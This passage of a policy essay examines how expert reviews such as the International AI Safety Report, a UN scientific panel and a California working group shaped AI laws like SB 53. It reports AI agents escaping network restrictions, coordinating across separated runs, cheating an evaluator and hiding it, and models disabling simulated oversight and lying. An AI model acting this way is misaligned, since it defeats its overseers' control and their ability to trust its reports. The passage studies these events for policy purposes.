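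The International AI Safety Report doesn't count the experts on each side either, so a legislator can't tell whether "some" means most of the field or a handful of people. The 1985 nuclear winter committee at least gave ranges for smoke and temperature. The 2026 summary also drops the first edition's separate category for experts who think loss of control is likely, leaving only those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to merit attention.

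The International AI Safety Report supports the book's argument more than its conclusion. Like the book, it states that developers cannot fully predict or control what a model will learn to do. It also cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how people reward them, which is one of the book's main worries. It does not endorse the conclusion that this would lead to everyone's death, which it attributes to some experts and not to the evidence.

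The section on loss of control does not use the word "superintelligence" or mention a ban. It lists choices for governments, including whether to support better testing and whether to regulate the access and permissions that AI systems have in different settings. It also describes a trade-off in restricting AI in critical places such as power grids. All of these rules would apply to systems that companies have already built, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop anyone from building the most dangerous ones. A senator who favored the ban could cite the report as evidence of the danger, but would need another source to argue for the ban itself.

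### One text, two sets of quotations

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, qualifies almost every alarming finding, so campaigners and their opponents can both quote it accurately. The table pairs what a campaigner might cite from it with what an opponent might cite on the same subject.

| Subject | A campaigner could cite | An opponent could cite |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome | Some experts give credence to the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | Other experts consider such outcomes implausible |
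| Today's systems | They show early signs of the relevant capabilities | The signs are "not at levels that would enable loss of control" |
| Deception | Models have disabled simulated oversight and lied about it | This happened in laboratories, and the attempts were usually clumsy |
| Working alone | The length of task that agents can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019 | Agents reliably fail on longer tasks |
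| Safety tests | Models can now often tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed | Evaluators are designing tests to catch this, with some early success |
| Timing | Managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance | Its likelihood, nature and timing are unusually ambiguous |

Both entries in the second row come from the same sentence. Anyone who quotes only half of it is accurate but misleading, much as Weinberger was when he chose among the nuclear winter committee's findings. More careful wording in the AI report cannot prevent this, since careful wording is what produces the two halves.

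The opponent's column was also likely to go out of date sooner. Its best entries describe what AI systems could not do at the end of 2025, and the International AI Safety Report said that the relevant capabilities were improving. The campaigner's column relies more on trends and on experts' views of the future, which a new generation of models does not refute.

Readers can also cite Bengio's views to dispute his own report, or the report to dispute his views. He now wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. That position is much closer to the book's than to anything in the 2026 report's section on loss of control. The official procedures gave him the final say over the text, so its moderation suggests that he kept his own opinions out of it. Opponents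 of regulation will still say that he was already campaigning against the danger when he judged it.

### Washington declines to sign

The first edition listed the US Department of Commerce, but the United States declined to back the second. When it came out, Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version. The department did not answer a reporter's question about the decision.

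Nobody has given a clear reason. The administration may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. Bengio said mildly that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better."

The refusal did not change the report, because governments had no veto over it. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other American universities wrote parts of it. The 29 countries that nominated a member of the advisory panel include China but not the United States.

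The US refusal to sign made the report less useful in Washington. A senator who quoted the 1963 pesticide report was quoting the president's own scientists, while one who quotes the 2026 AI report is quoting a document that the British Crown owns and the US government would not endorse. Weiss's finding about trusted sources suggests that this weakens the report most in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based.

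The refusal is harder to explain as a way of playing down the danger. An administration that wanted expert support for doing nothing could have signed the report and quoted the right-hand column of the table. Weinberger did much the same with a report his department had paid for. American officials gave up that option by staying away, which suggests that they objected to the international process, or to any official discussion of AI risk, more than to particular findings.

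### A second panel with the same chairman

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and later appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as representatives of their countries, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). UN officials may not review or approve the panel's findings. Its first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel publishes annual reports, which leave out military uses of AI, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

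The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) appeared on 1 July. Like the Bletchley report, it offers evidence relevant to policy but recommends no particular policy. It covers a much wider range of subjects, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven fields, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

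On control, the February report had emphasized what AI systems could not yet do. The July panel instead wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of such cases was accumulating, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported that the panel also expected agents to soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Both reports' statements can be true, but the panel's is much harder to quote in favor of waiting.

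UN officials presented the panel's work as a verdict that governments could act on. In a United Nations press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, called the findings on AI's unequal benefits "independently verified, and impossible to set aside." The panel had avoided recommending anything, but Secretary-General António Guterres, who received its report, told governments the same day "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

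Delegates discussed the preliminary report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the meeting as one of several that summer, including a large AI conference in Shanghai and a G7 summit where AI executives joined national leaders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

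Bengio, who has also campaigned on the question, led both reviews, so they are not independent. The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members from every region, which gives the panel a wider base than the earlier report's 29 nominating countries. The panel's agreement with that report still gives lawmakers weaker support than agreement between two panels with different leaders would.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

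That summer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, some of the agents got around their network restrictions between May and July and communicated with agents in other runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they did all this without a person directing the individual steps.

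Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reported that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The scale surprised people who had pictured a single misbehaving program.

Bengio had described much of this risk in advance. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 20 February, he said a major new danger was the rise of agents that run for long periods, hold passwords, use the internet and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Five months later, agents with those features had broken into a company's systems. The February report's statement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control was still true by its own definition, because people stopped the agents. But the difference between loss of control, as the report defined it, and what had happened was now much harder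 to explain to the public.

The International AI Safety Report, published in February, uses "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defined the term more broadly in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York. Its definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident falls well short of the first definition but comes close to meeting the second, because for a time the agents' developers were not reliably directing or constraining them. Lawmakers who quote one document's conclusion with the other's definition will overstate or understate the danger.

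Bengio said the incident combined the three conditions from the February report in a real system, not a laboratory. The system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Common Dreams article *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why this worried the panel. Developers can often reduce a system's random mistakes by making it more competent, but if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal, better planning can make the unwanted behavior worse.

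The panel also acknowledged a simpler explanation, neglected cybersecurity, which it called "the default interpretation and immediate lesson". It listed failures in network isolation, password handling, monitoring and response. LeCun goes further and argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. One break-in is not enough to show which view is right, since poor security let the agents out and an unwanted goal gave them a reason to leave. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen, but it said this uncertainty is no evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The 1985 committee similarly worried that readers would take a lack of firm conclusions for a refutation.

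Journalists then made the brief sound more prescriptive than it was. Digital Trends reported that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "wants" activity logs, limits on agents' tools and switches to shut down dangerous behavior, but the brief presents methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and makes no recommendations. Later writers exaggerated the 1963 pesticide report in much the same way.

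### What governments did next

Bengio spoke to the UN Security Council two days after the brief came out (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He began with the incidents and told the members that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a human had committed them. He criticized the companies for admitting that their products pose catastrophic risks while offering no convincing technical solution. He had spent two years supervising cautious summaries of the evidence, but the agents' break-ins gave him a stronger opening for this audience.

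That same month, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted companies to start by keeping the most advanced models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. The proposal goes further than the February report but stops well short of the ban the book calls for.

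The European Union saw no need for a new law, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In the same week, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. The decision restored one form of international cooperation eight months after Washington refused to sign the report. The incidents are a likelier cause than the report, which had not changed since February, though either government may have had more than one reason.

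On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, agreed on a text in a remote meeting that President Emmanuel Macron convened. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that they support independent evaluations covering malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory of non-sensitive results. Developers are to plan ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. Britain wants to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

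None of these measures is a statute, so none reaches the first step on the four-step scale, which counts only what legislatures do. The EU's AI Act is more relevant, but it was adopted in 2024, before the first full edition of the report, and its preamble already mentions unintended problems of control in general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice followed in July 2025 and asks the companies that sign it to assess loss of control as one of four specified risks. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, so any expert influence on it came at least partly through his direct participation and not only through a published report. California passed its law after an expert report that the state itself had commissioned.

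Legislators' use of the two AI reviews is harder to trace than ministers'. Ministers wrote the forewords to the 2026 edition, and Singapore's minister Josephine Teo discussed it on a panel in Delhi. A similar mention in a parliamentary debate would show that the speaker had heard of the report, but a borrowed definition would be much stronger evidence of its use. If a bill in Congress or at Westminster defined loss of control by the difficulty of regaining it, or regulated AI agents by their access, their permissions and the importance of the systems they interact with, its drafters would almost certainly have read Bengio and colleagues, who list the same three features of agents. Registration numbers on pesticide labels provided this kind of evidence in 1964.

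### Three readings of an unfinished record

The Paris text is the best evidence for the view that a review certifies a warning. Loss of control was once a concern raised by a few researchers and in books like Yudkowsky and Soares's. Two international panels then treated it as a serious subject, and seven companies and a group of governments now name it as something that independent evaluators should check. But the Bletchley governments had listed control among the risks in 2023, before either panel had written anything, so the reviews may have kept the subject on the agenda without putting it there.

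Supporters of the deflation view can point to the gap between the book and the report. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that everyone would die. The report described a scenario that "some experts" find plausible, gave it no probability, and said that AI systems of the time could not bring it about. Anyone who consulted the February text for a verdict on the book would have come away calmer. But supporters of this view lack an example of an official using the text as Weinberger used the nuclear winter report. Virkkunen argued for doing nothing more because Europe already had a law, not because the experts were unsure. The American administration did not cite the experts' doubts either, at least in explaining its refusal to sign.

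The politics view explains the timing best. The accord, the Security Council speech, the scientists' letter and the Paris text all came within about four months of the break-in, and at least seven months after the February report. The four conditions from the ozone and tobacco cases also fit the weak results. An event had alarmed the public, and in Europe regulators already had legal powers. But the most advanced AI systems have no cheap substitute, and their makers are rich, though some of them have begun to ask for rules. One would therefore expect promises without penalties, which is what the autumn produced. According to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Stanford's AI100 project found in its first general review in five years that international talks on AI safety had made no progress since 2023. The project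 blamed fragmented declarations without legal force and the American and Chinese view of AI as a race to win.

The content of the measures can help separate the incidents' influence from that of the reviews. A government reacting only to the break-in would concentrate on containing agents that can hack, as the scientists' letter in October does. A government that had absorbed the reviews would also ask about agents' goals and whether they can recognize a test. The Paris text is slightly closer to the second response because it includes evaluations for loss of control, but so far the evidence is one phrase in a voluntary agreement. Laws that pass before the UN panel's next annual report cannot have been influenced by it. If drafts change soon after the report comes out, that will be the first good evidence in this case that a review altered what lawmakers wrote.

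## Must a review recommend laws, and must someone answer it?

Neither of the two international AI panels is allowed to tell governments which laws to pass. Many scientists and officials think expert panels should not recommend laws, because a panel that does can look like one more campaigner. Kennedy's pesticide panel, however, proposed four amendments to federal law, and Congress passed two of them within a year.

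The three views of official reviews disagree for the first time on how much it matters whether a panel recommends laws. If reviews help by giving lawmakers grounds to act, a panel that proposes nothing may do only part of its job. If reviews tend to weaken warnings, a rule against proposals could be one cause, since it leaves officials with a list of findings and uncertainties that they can acknowledge and then ignore. On the politics view, the rule hardly matters, because lawmakers who want a law will find someone to write it. A related question is whether anyone must reply to a panel, whatever it says.

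### What advisers can offer

A legislator who accepts that a danger is real still has to decide who must do what, by when, and what happens to those who refuse. Few have the staff to work this out alone, which is the main argument for having reviews propose laws. The 1963 pesticide report offers a rough comparison. Besides proposing four amendments, the panel called for an end to persistent toxic pesticides, but it proposed no law to achieve this, and Congress passed none for years. Ending their use would have cost farmers and manufacturers far more than printing a number on a label, however, so the lack of a proposed law may not explain the delay.

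The argument against recommending laws is that an atmospheric chemist knows more than a senator about smoke, but not about how much the country should give up to be safer. Once a panel recommends a law, everyone who dislikes the law has a reason to attack the panel. Richard Perle attacked Carl Sagan in this way in 1985, dismissing his criticism of the Pentagon as a policy pronouncement with no science in it.

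Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, thinks advisers have more than these two choices, and *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles. The pure scientist takes no interest in the decision. The science arbiter answers factual questions that officials ask. The issue advocate argues for one course of action. The honest broker sets out a range of options, with the likely results of each, and leaves the decision to others. Pielke thinks an arbiter's facts can settle a matter only when people share a goal and the science is fairly certain. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to live, so a forecast nearly decides what they should do, but scientific facts could not settle an argument about abortion. Pielke is most critical of experts who claim to stick to the science while steering readers toward the policy they prefer, which a rule against recommendations does not prevent.

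Advanced AI falls between Pielke's examples of the tornado and abortion. Nobody in the debate wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about how likely one is and what they would give up to avoid it. By his reasoning, a panel should therefore lay out the options. The International AI Safety Report does this in part, but its section on loss of control leaves out the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want. An honest broker would include it, if only to show what people would have to give up.

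Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, doubts that anyone can fix the line between science and policy in advance. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she examined the committees that advise the EPA and the FDA, and found scientists and officials always negotiating over which questions counted as scientific. For example, the FDA used to allow one hundredth of the lowest dose that harmed an animal, though nothing in toxicology makes a hundredth the right fraction. Jasanoff found that committees kept their authority best when they and the agency had room to settle such questions together. If she is right, a panel that makes no recommendations has still made some policy choices, though it may gain trust by appearing not to.

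### A veto, a panel and a second bill

California is the closest case to an experiment, because its legislature passed one AI safety bill before an expert review and another after it. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have overseen these rules, and a developer whose model caused harm could have had to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent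 for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three academic leaders to prepare such an analysis: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

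Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished the report in June. They declined to argue for or against any particular bill, but offered eight principles that officials "could consider" when writing one. In how far they went toward recommending laws, they fell between Kennedy's panel and Bengio's writers.

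Bommasani and colleagues took most of their basic account of AI's abilities and risks from the first edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, including its three kinds of risk and its list of dangers for which the evidence was unclear but growing. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan both reviewed their draft. Bengio's rules kept his report from proposing policies, but the panel that brought its findings to Sacramento was free to do so. Bommasani and colleagues argued that because the evidence was incomplete, the state should adopt policies that produce more of it, such as public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

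Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. That spring, the bill would have protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, both ideas from SB 1047. In July, a few weeks after the final report, he added safety disclosures and incident reporting and presented them as the working group's recommendations. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI, and reports that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states.

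### Eight principles and one law

The table sets the report's principles, in shortened form, beside the law as Newsom signed it.

| The report's principle | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| 1. Balance AI's benefits against its material risks | States this in its opening findings, nearly word for word |
| 2. Use many kinds of evidence, including history and simulations | Covers foreseeable catastrophes, not only harms that have already happened |
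| 3. Make good choices early, while they can still shape the technology | Makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but sets no standard for what is safe |
| 4. Align companies' incentives with safety, and verify their claims | States the first half; makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but not hire any |
| 5. Require more transparency | Requires a public report with each new model; leaves out where the training data came from and how people use the model |
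| 6. Protect whistleblowers, support outside evaluators, share information with the public | Protects employees who work on safety risks; leaves out contractors and outside researchers |
| 7. Collect reports of harmful events | Makes developers report serious incidents and lets the public report them |
| 8. Choose thresholds that fit the goal, and keep them up to date | Uses computing power and company revenue; orders a yearly review of both |

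The copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), shows that its drafters had read the report closely. Five of the report's eight principles reappear in the law's opening findings, some almost unchanged. In the sixth principle, Bommasani and colleagues named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as the key instruments of transparency. The drafters kept that sentence but removed third-party evaluations. They also dropped the fifth principle's reference to a "trust-but-verify approach", the motto of the whole report.

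Legislators also cut back the law's duties. An earlier version required independent audits starting in 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed the audits, among other things, to meet opponents' objections, even though the audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so those protections do not cover outside testers whom a developer might hire to look for dangers.

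The drafters followed the report more closely on technical matters. Bommasani and colleagues had advised judging any threshold by how early a developer can know that it applies, how easily someone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three things each year when it advises the legislature on updating the law's definitions. This similarity is stronger evidence of influence than the registration numbers on pesticide labels, because the Agriculture Department had suggested those before Kennedy's panel did.

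The legislature did not follow the report's most specific warning about thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against deciding who must comply by company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They thought computing power might serve as a first filter but shouldn't be used alone. Under SB 53, any developer that uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model must meet basic reporting duties. The stricter duties, including the safety framework, apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's first filter is therefore computing power, but its second is revenue rather than risk. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the most expensive models, and a year later he signed a law with the same feature. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that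 smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that another law might then be necessary.

The bill's findings state that the working group "has recommended sound principles" and cite the report, together with testimony at hearings, as evidence of the advances that could make AI catastrophic. The committee's analysis first says that the bill seeks to carry out the report's recommendations, and later that it includes some of them. Critics of the bill also cited the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its passage on company size to argue against the revenue threshold, and a passage on security to argue against the disclosure rules. Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers, supported the bill and wrote that it put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure, although the audits, the clearest means of verification,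 had already been removed.

The working group advised that incident reporting start with a narrow set of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury the important ones. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophe has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether it does. The public may never learn how the state treated the break-in, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the yearly summary will leave out names.

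### What the California case supports

SB 1047 would have reached the fourth step of the four-step scale because it barred the release of some models, while SB 53 reaches only the third. Newsom's veto and the industry's objections weakened the law more than the experts did, though a supporter of the deflation view could say that the review gave Newsom a respectable way to replace a strong bill with a mild one. He had vetoed SB 1047 before the panel met, and several of the later cuts went against the panel's advice.

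The case also bears on whether the experts should have written a bill themselves. Where they gave detailed advice that cost companies little, the law follows it closely. But a detailed clause on independent audits was in the bill for months and was still removed. We can only guess what would have happened if the panel had drafted that clause. It might have been more embarrassing to remove, but the Chamber of Commerce might also have had a reason to attack the panel instead of quoting it. The safest conclusion is that detailed advice affects the parts of a law that nobody powerful is fighting over.

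New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, at about the time the California group reported, without waiting for a commissioned review of its own. The version that California's committee compared with SB 53 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, and it protected contractors. New York's legislators evidently did not need an expert panel to support a law, and neither did California's, who had already passed SB 1047. California's governor did need one, which may be why he became the most important reader of the group's report.

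### The climate panel and the 1992 convention

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual example of expert review that helps lawmakers without telling them what to do. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then go through each summary for policymakers line by line, while the lead scientists check that the wording still fits the evidence. A delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. The procedure tends to make the summaries cautious, but a government that has agreed to every line can't easily dismiss them later. Governments had no such say over the International AI Safety Report, so the United States could decline to sign.

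The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. It published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. This seems to show that experts can leave policy proposals to others.

Despite its reputation, the 1990 report did cover what a climate treaty might contain. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly had asked the panel to address the science and "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". One of the panel's three working groups dealt with possible responses, and its report included a list of such elements. Governments therefore had an outline before they had a negotiating committee, but no recommendation to adopt any particular limit.

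Diplomats wrote the treaty proposal. In December 1990 the General Assembly created a committee to negotiate the treaty and wanted it ready for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, which gave them a public deadline. They also had a model in the ozone agreements, where governments had first signed a general convention in Vienna and added numerical limits two years later in Montreal.

The convention was much weaker than the science might have suggested. According to the 1990 scientific summary, keeping carbon dioxide in the air at its level at the time would require an immediate cut of more than 60 percent in emissions from human activities. The convention adopted the goal of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a safe level, but it asked developed countries only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The United States had opposed binding targets. A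 formal recommendation of a 60 percent cut would hardly have changed this, since the delegates already knew the figure. The politics view explains the weak targets well, while the panel's report and the outline in it help explain why there was a treaty at all.

The convention also required its members to review, at their first conference, whether developed countries' commitments were adequate, given the best available science. At that conference, in Berlin in 1995, they decided the commitments were not adequate and began the talks that produced the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding targets for developed countries. Most expert reviews have no set date on which someone must say whether their findings call for further action.

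### Laws that make someone answer

A duty to respond requires an official or agency to answer a review's findings by a set date. Section 1107 placed this duty on the Pentagon over nuclear winter, and Caspar Weinberger met it without changing his policy. It led to a hearing and gave his critics a public record, and a duty only to reply can be expected to do little more.

The European Union's AI Act instead provides for a Scientific Panel, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that it meets the Act's test for systemic risk, they can send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned statement of the facts. The Commission may then ask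 the company for documents, evaluate the model and require changes. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to these alerts in the California report as a way to catch dangerous models that numerical thresholds miss, but SB 53 has no comparable mechanism.

An alert can lead to official action but does not require it, because the Act lets the Commission decide whether to use its powers. It is also much narrower than a recommendation, since the experts identify one model and explain their suspicion. The legislature has already set the remedies in law, which avoids part of the argument over proposals and lets the panel stay close to the role of Pielke's arbiter.

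The alert system was slow to start. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on qualified alerts to watch general-purpose models for a year, until it gained its full powers of investigation in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel that sends these alerts until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send one for ten of those twelve months. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that the panel had 60 experts with two-year terms.

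The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists warning the AI Office of systemic risks as one of the panel's core responsibilities. No alert seems to have been made public in the panel's first months, although the Commission might not announce one immediately. The Hugging Face break-in, which became public six weeks after the panel's members were appointed, was an obvious subject for an alert. But it involved agents in a developer's own training and tests, which the Act covers less clearly than models on the market.

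Older laws impose firmer duties. The table compares the main types with the European alerts and the yearly advice under SB 53.

| Who advises | Who must answer | What the answer must contain |
|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board, after accidents | The Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | Whether the department will adopt each recommendation, with reasons for any refusal |
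| UK Climate Change Committee, in yearly progress reports | The government, by mid-October | A reply to the points raised |
| US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | The EPA, when it proposes an air quality standard | Reasons for any important departure from the committee's advice |
| EU Scientific Panel, by qualified alert | Nobody, though the Commission may act | No required content |
| California's Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | Nobody | No required content |

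The air quality rule has the strongest effect because companies, states and campaigners can sue over it. In 2006 the EPA kept its yearly limit on fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although its advisers had recommended 13 to 14. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained how the higher limit protected the public, and sent the standard back. The EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012. Rejecting the advisers' recommendation without adequate explanation had left the standard open to legal challenge, much as serious doubts about a pesticide's safety left its approval open to challenge after the 1964 act.

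A second case shows how a panel can lose some of that protection. In 2008 the EPA set its limit for ozone at ground level, where the gas harms people's lungs, above the range its advisers recommended. The same court accepted the health standard in *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013). The judges found it unclear whether the advisers had reached a scientific conclusion that people would be harmed at the lower level or had made a policy judgment about how cautious to be. The agency would have needed a scientific answer to reject a scientific conclusion, but it needed only a reasonable explanation to depart from a policy judgment. The ruling gives some legal support to those who want experts to keep findings and proposals apart, which experts can do by labeling each clearly, without dropping the proposals.

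All these duties fall on ministers and agencies. A legislature can order an agency to reply to experts, but it can't easily bind itself, because the next legislature can repeal or ignore the promise. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The final version only lets the Department of Technology advise the legislature, which can ignore the advice. Duties to respond therefore affect new laws mostly indirectly, by putting officials' reasons on record for senators, reporters or judges to use.

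### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test the claim about trust by randomly giving legislators and their staff one of two versions of the same findings, with or without a proposed law, then asking how much they trust the panel and what they would do. The answers of people who dislike regulation would matter most, because a proposal might alienate them. If they trust the panel equally in both cases, the main argument against recommending laws fails. If a proposal sharply reduces their trust and makes supporters of regulation only slightly more willing to act, a rule like the one for the AI report makes sense.

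Successive drafts of bills are the best evidence on the claim about action. The drafts of SB 53, for example, adopted much of a report that offered principles but no bill. Historians would need a few dozen such cases, sorted by whether the review drafted legal text, offered principles or only reported findings. They would also have to record how much each change burdened the people it bound, because otherwise they would mostly be measuring which requests were easy to grant.

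Researchers could test whether a duty to respond helps by comparing recipients of National Transportation Safety Board recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply by a deadline, while airlines, manufacturers and states have no legal duty to reply. If federal officials adopt similar recommendations more often or sooner than the others do, the deadline is probably helping, though federal agencies also differ from airlines in other ways.

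California will soon provide its own evidence on this question. The Department of Technology's first advice on SB 53's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The working group has already warned against thresholds based on company size, and the industry's main associations have quoted that warning. If the department repeats it and the legislature keeps the $500 million threshold, lawmakers will have received the same specific recommendation twice and rejected it without having to explain why.

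## How do lawmakers treat an uncertain verdict?

The California working group admitted that its evidence was incomplete and advised legislators to pass rules that would produce more evidence. In 1985 Caspar Weinberger treated a similar admission about nuclear winter as a reason to leave policy alone. People who think reviews help lawmakers act can argue that a panel gives lawmakers grounds to act whenever it finds a danger plausible, even if it also lists its doubts. People who think reviews weaken warnings expect officials to quote mostly the doubts. People who think politics decides the outcome expect lawmakers to interpret doubt in whichever way suits them.

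How lawmakers treat an uncertain verdict depends largely on the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence of harm or of safety must be before anyone acts. Legislators usually set this standard, often without saying so, and the same finding can justify acting under one standard and waiting under another.

### One finding under three standards

In an invented example, a product has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 5 would prevent the loss entirely. A panel studies the product and reports exactly these figures.

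Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and a precaution that would prevent the loss costs 5. A legislator who requires proof of harm does nothing, because the product is probably harmless. A legislator who requires proof of safety orders the precaution, because a 10 percent chance of harm remains. A legislator who compares expected losses also orders it, because 10 percent of 100 is 10, twice the cost of the precaution. If the chance were only 2 percent, the expected loss would be 2, and the precaution would no longer be worth its cost.

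| Standard of proof | 10 percent chance of harm | 2 percent chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm must be proven | Wait, at an average loss of 10 | Wait, at an average loss of 2 |
| Safety must be proven | Act, at a cost of 5 | Act, at a cost of 5 |
| Expected losses decide | Act, at a cost of 5 | Wait, at an average loss of 2 |

Comparing losses gives the cheapest result in both columns, but it requires numbers that panels often won't provide. In this example, the precaution is worth buying only if the chance of harm is above 5 percent. If a panel put the chance between 1 and 20 percent, the legislator still wouldn't know whether to buy it. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works, and rises to 10 percent if it prevents only half of the loss.

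Nobody can literally prove that a product is safe, because no study can rule out harm to every person at every dose. Laws that put the burden of proof on manufacturers therefore require less than certainty, as Kennedy's pesticide panel did when it asked for restrictions wherever there was "reasonable doubt" of safety.

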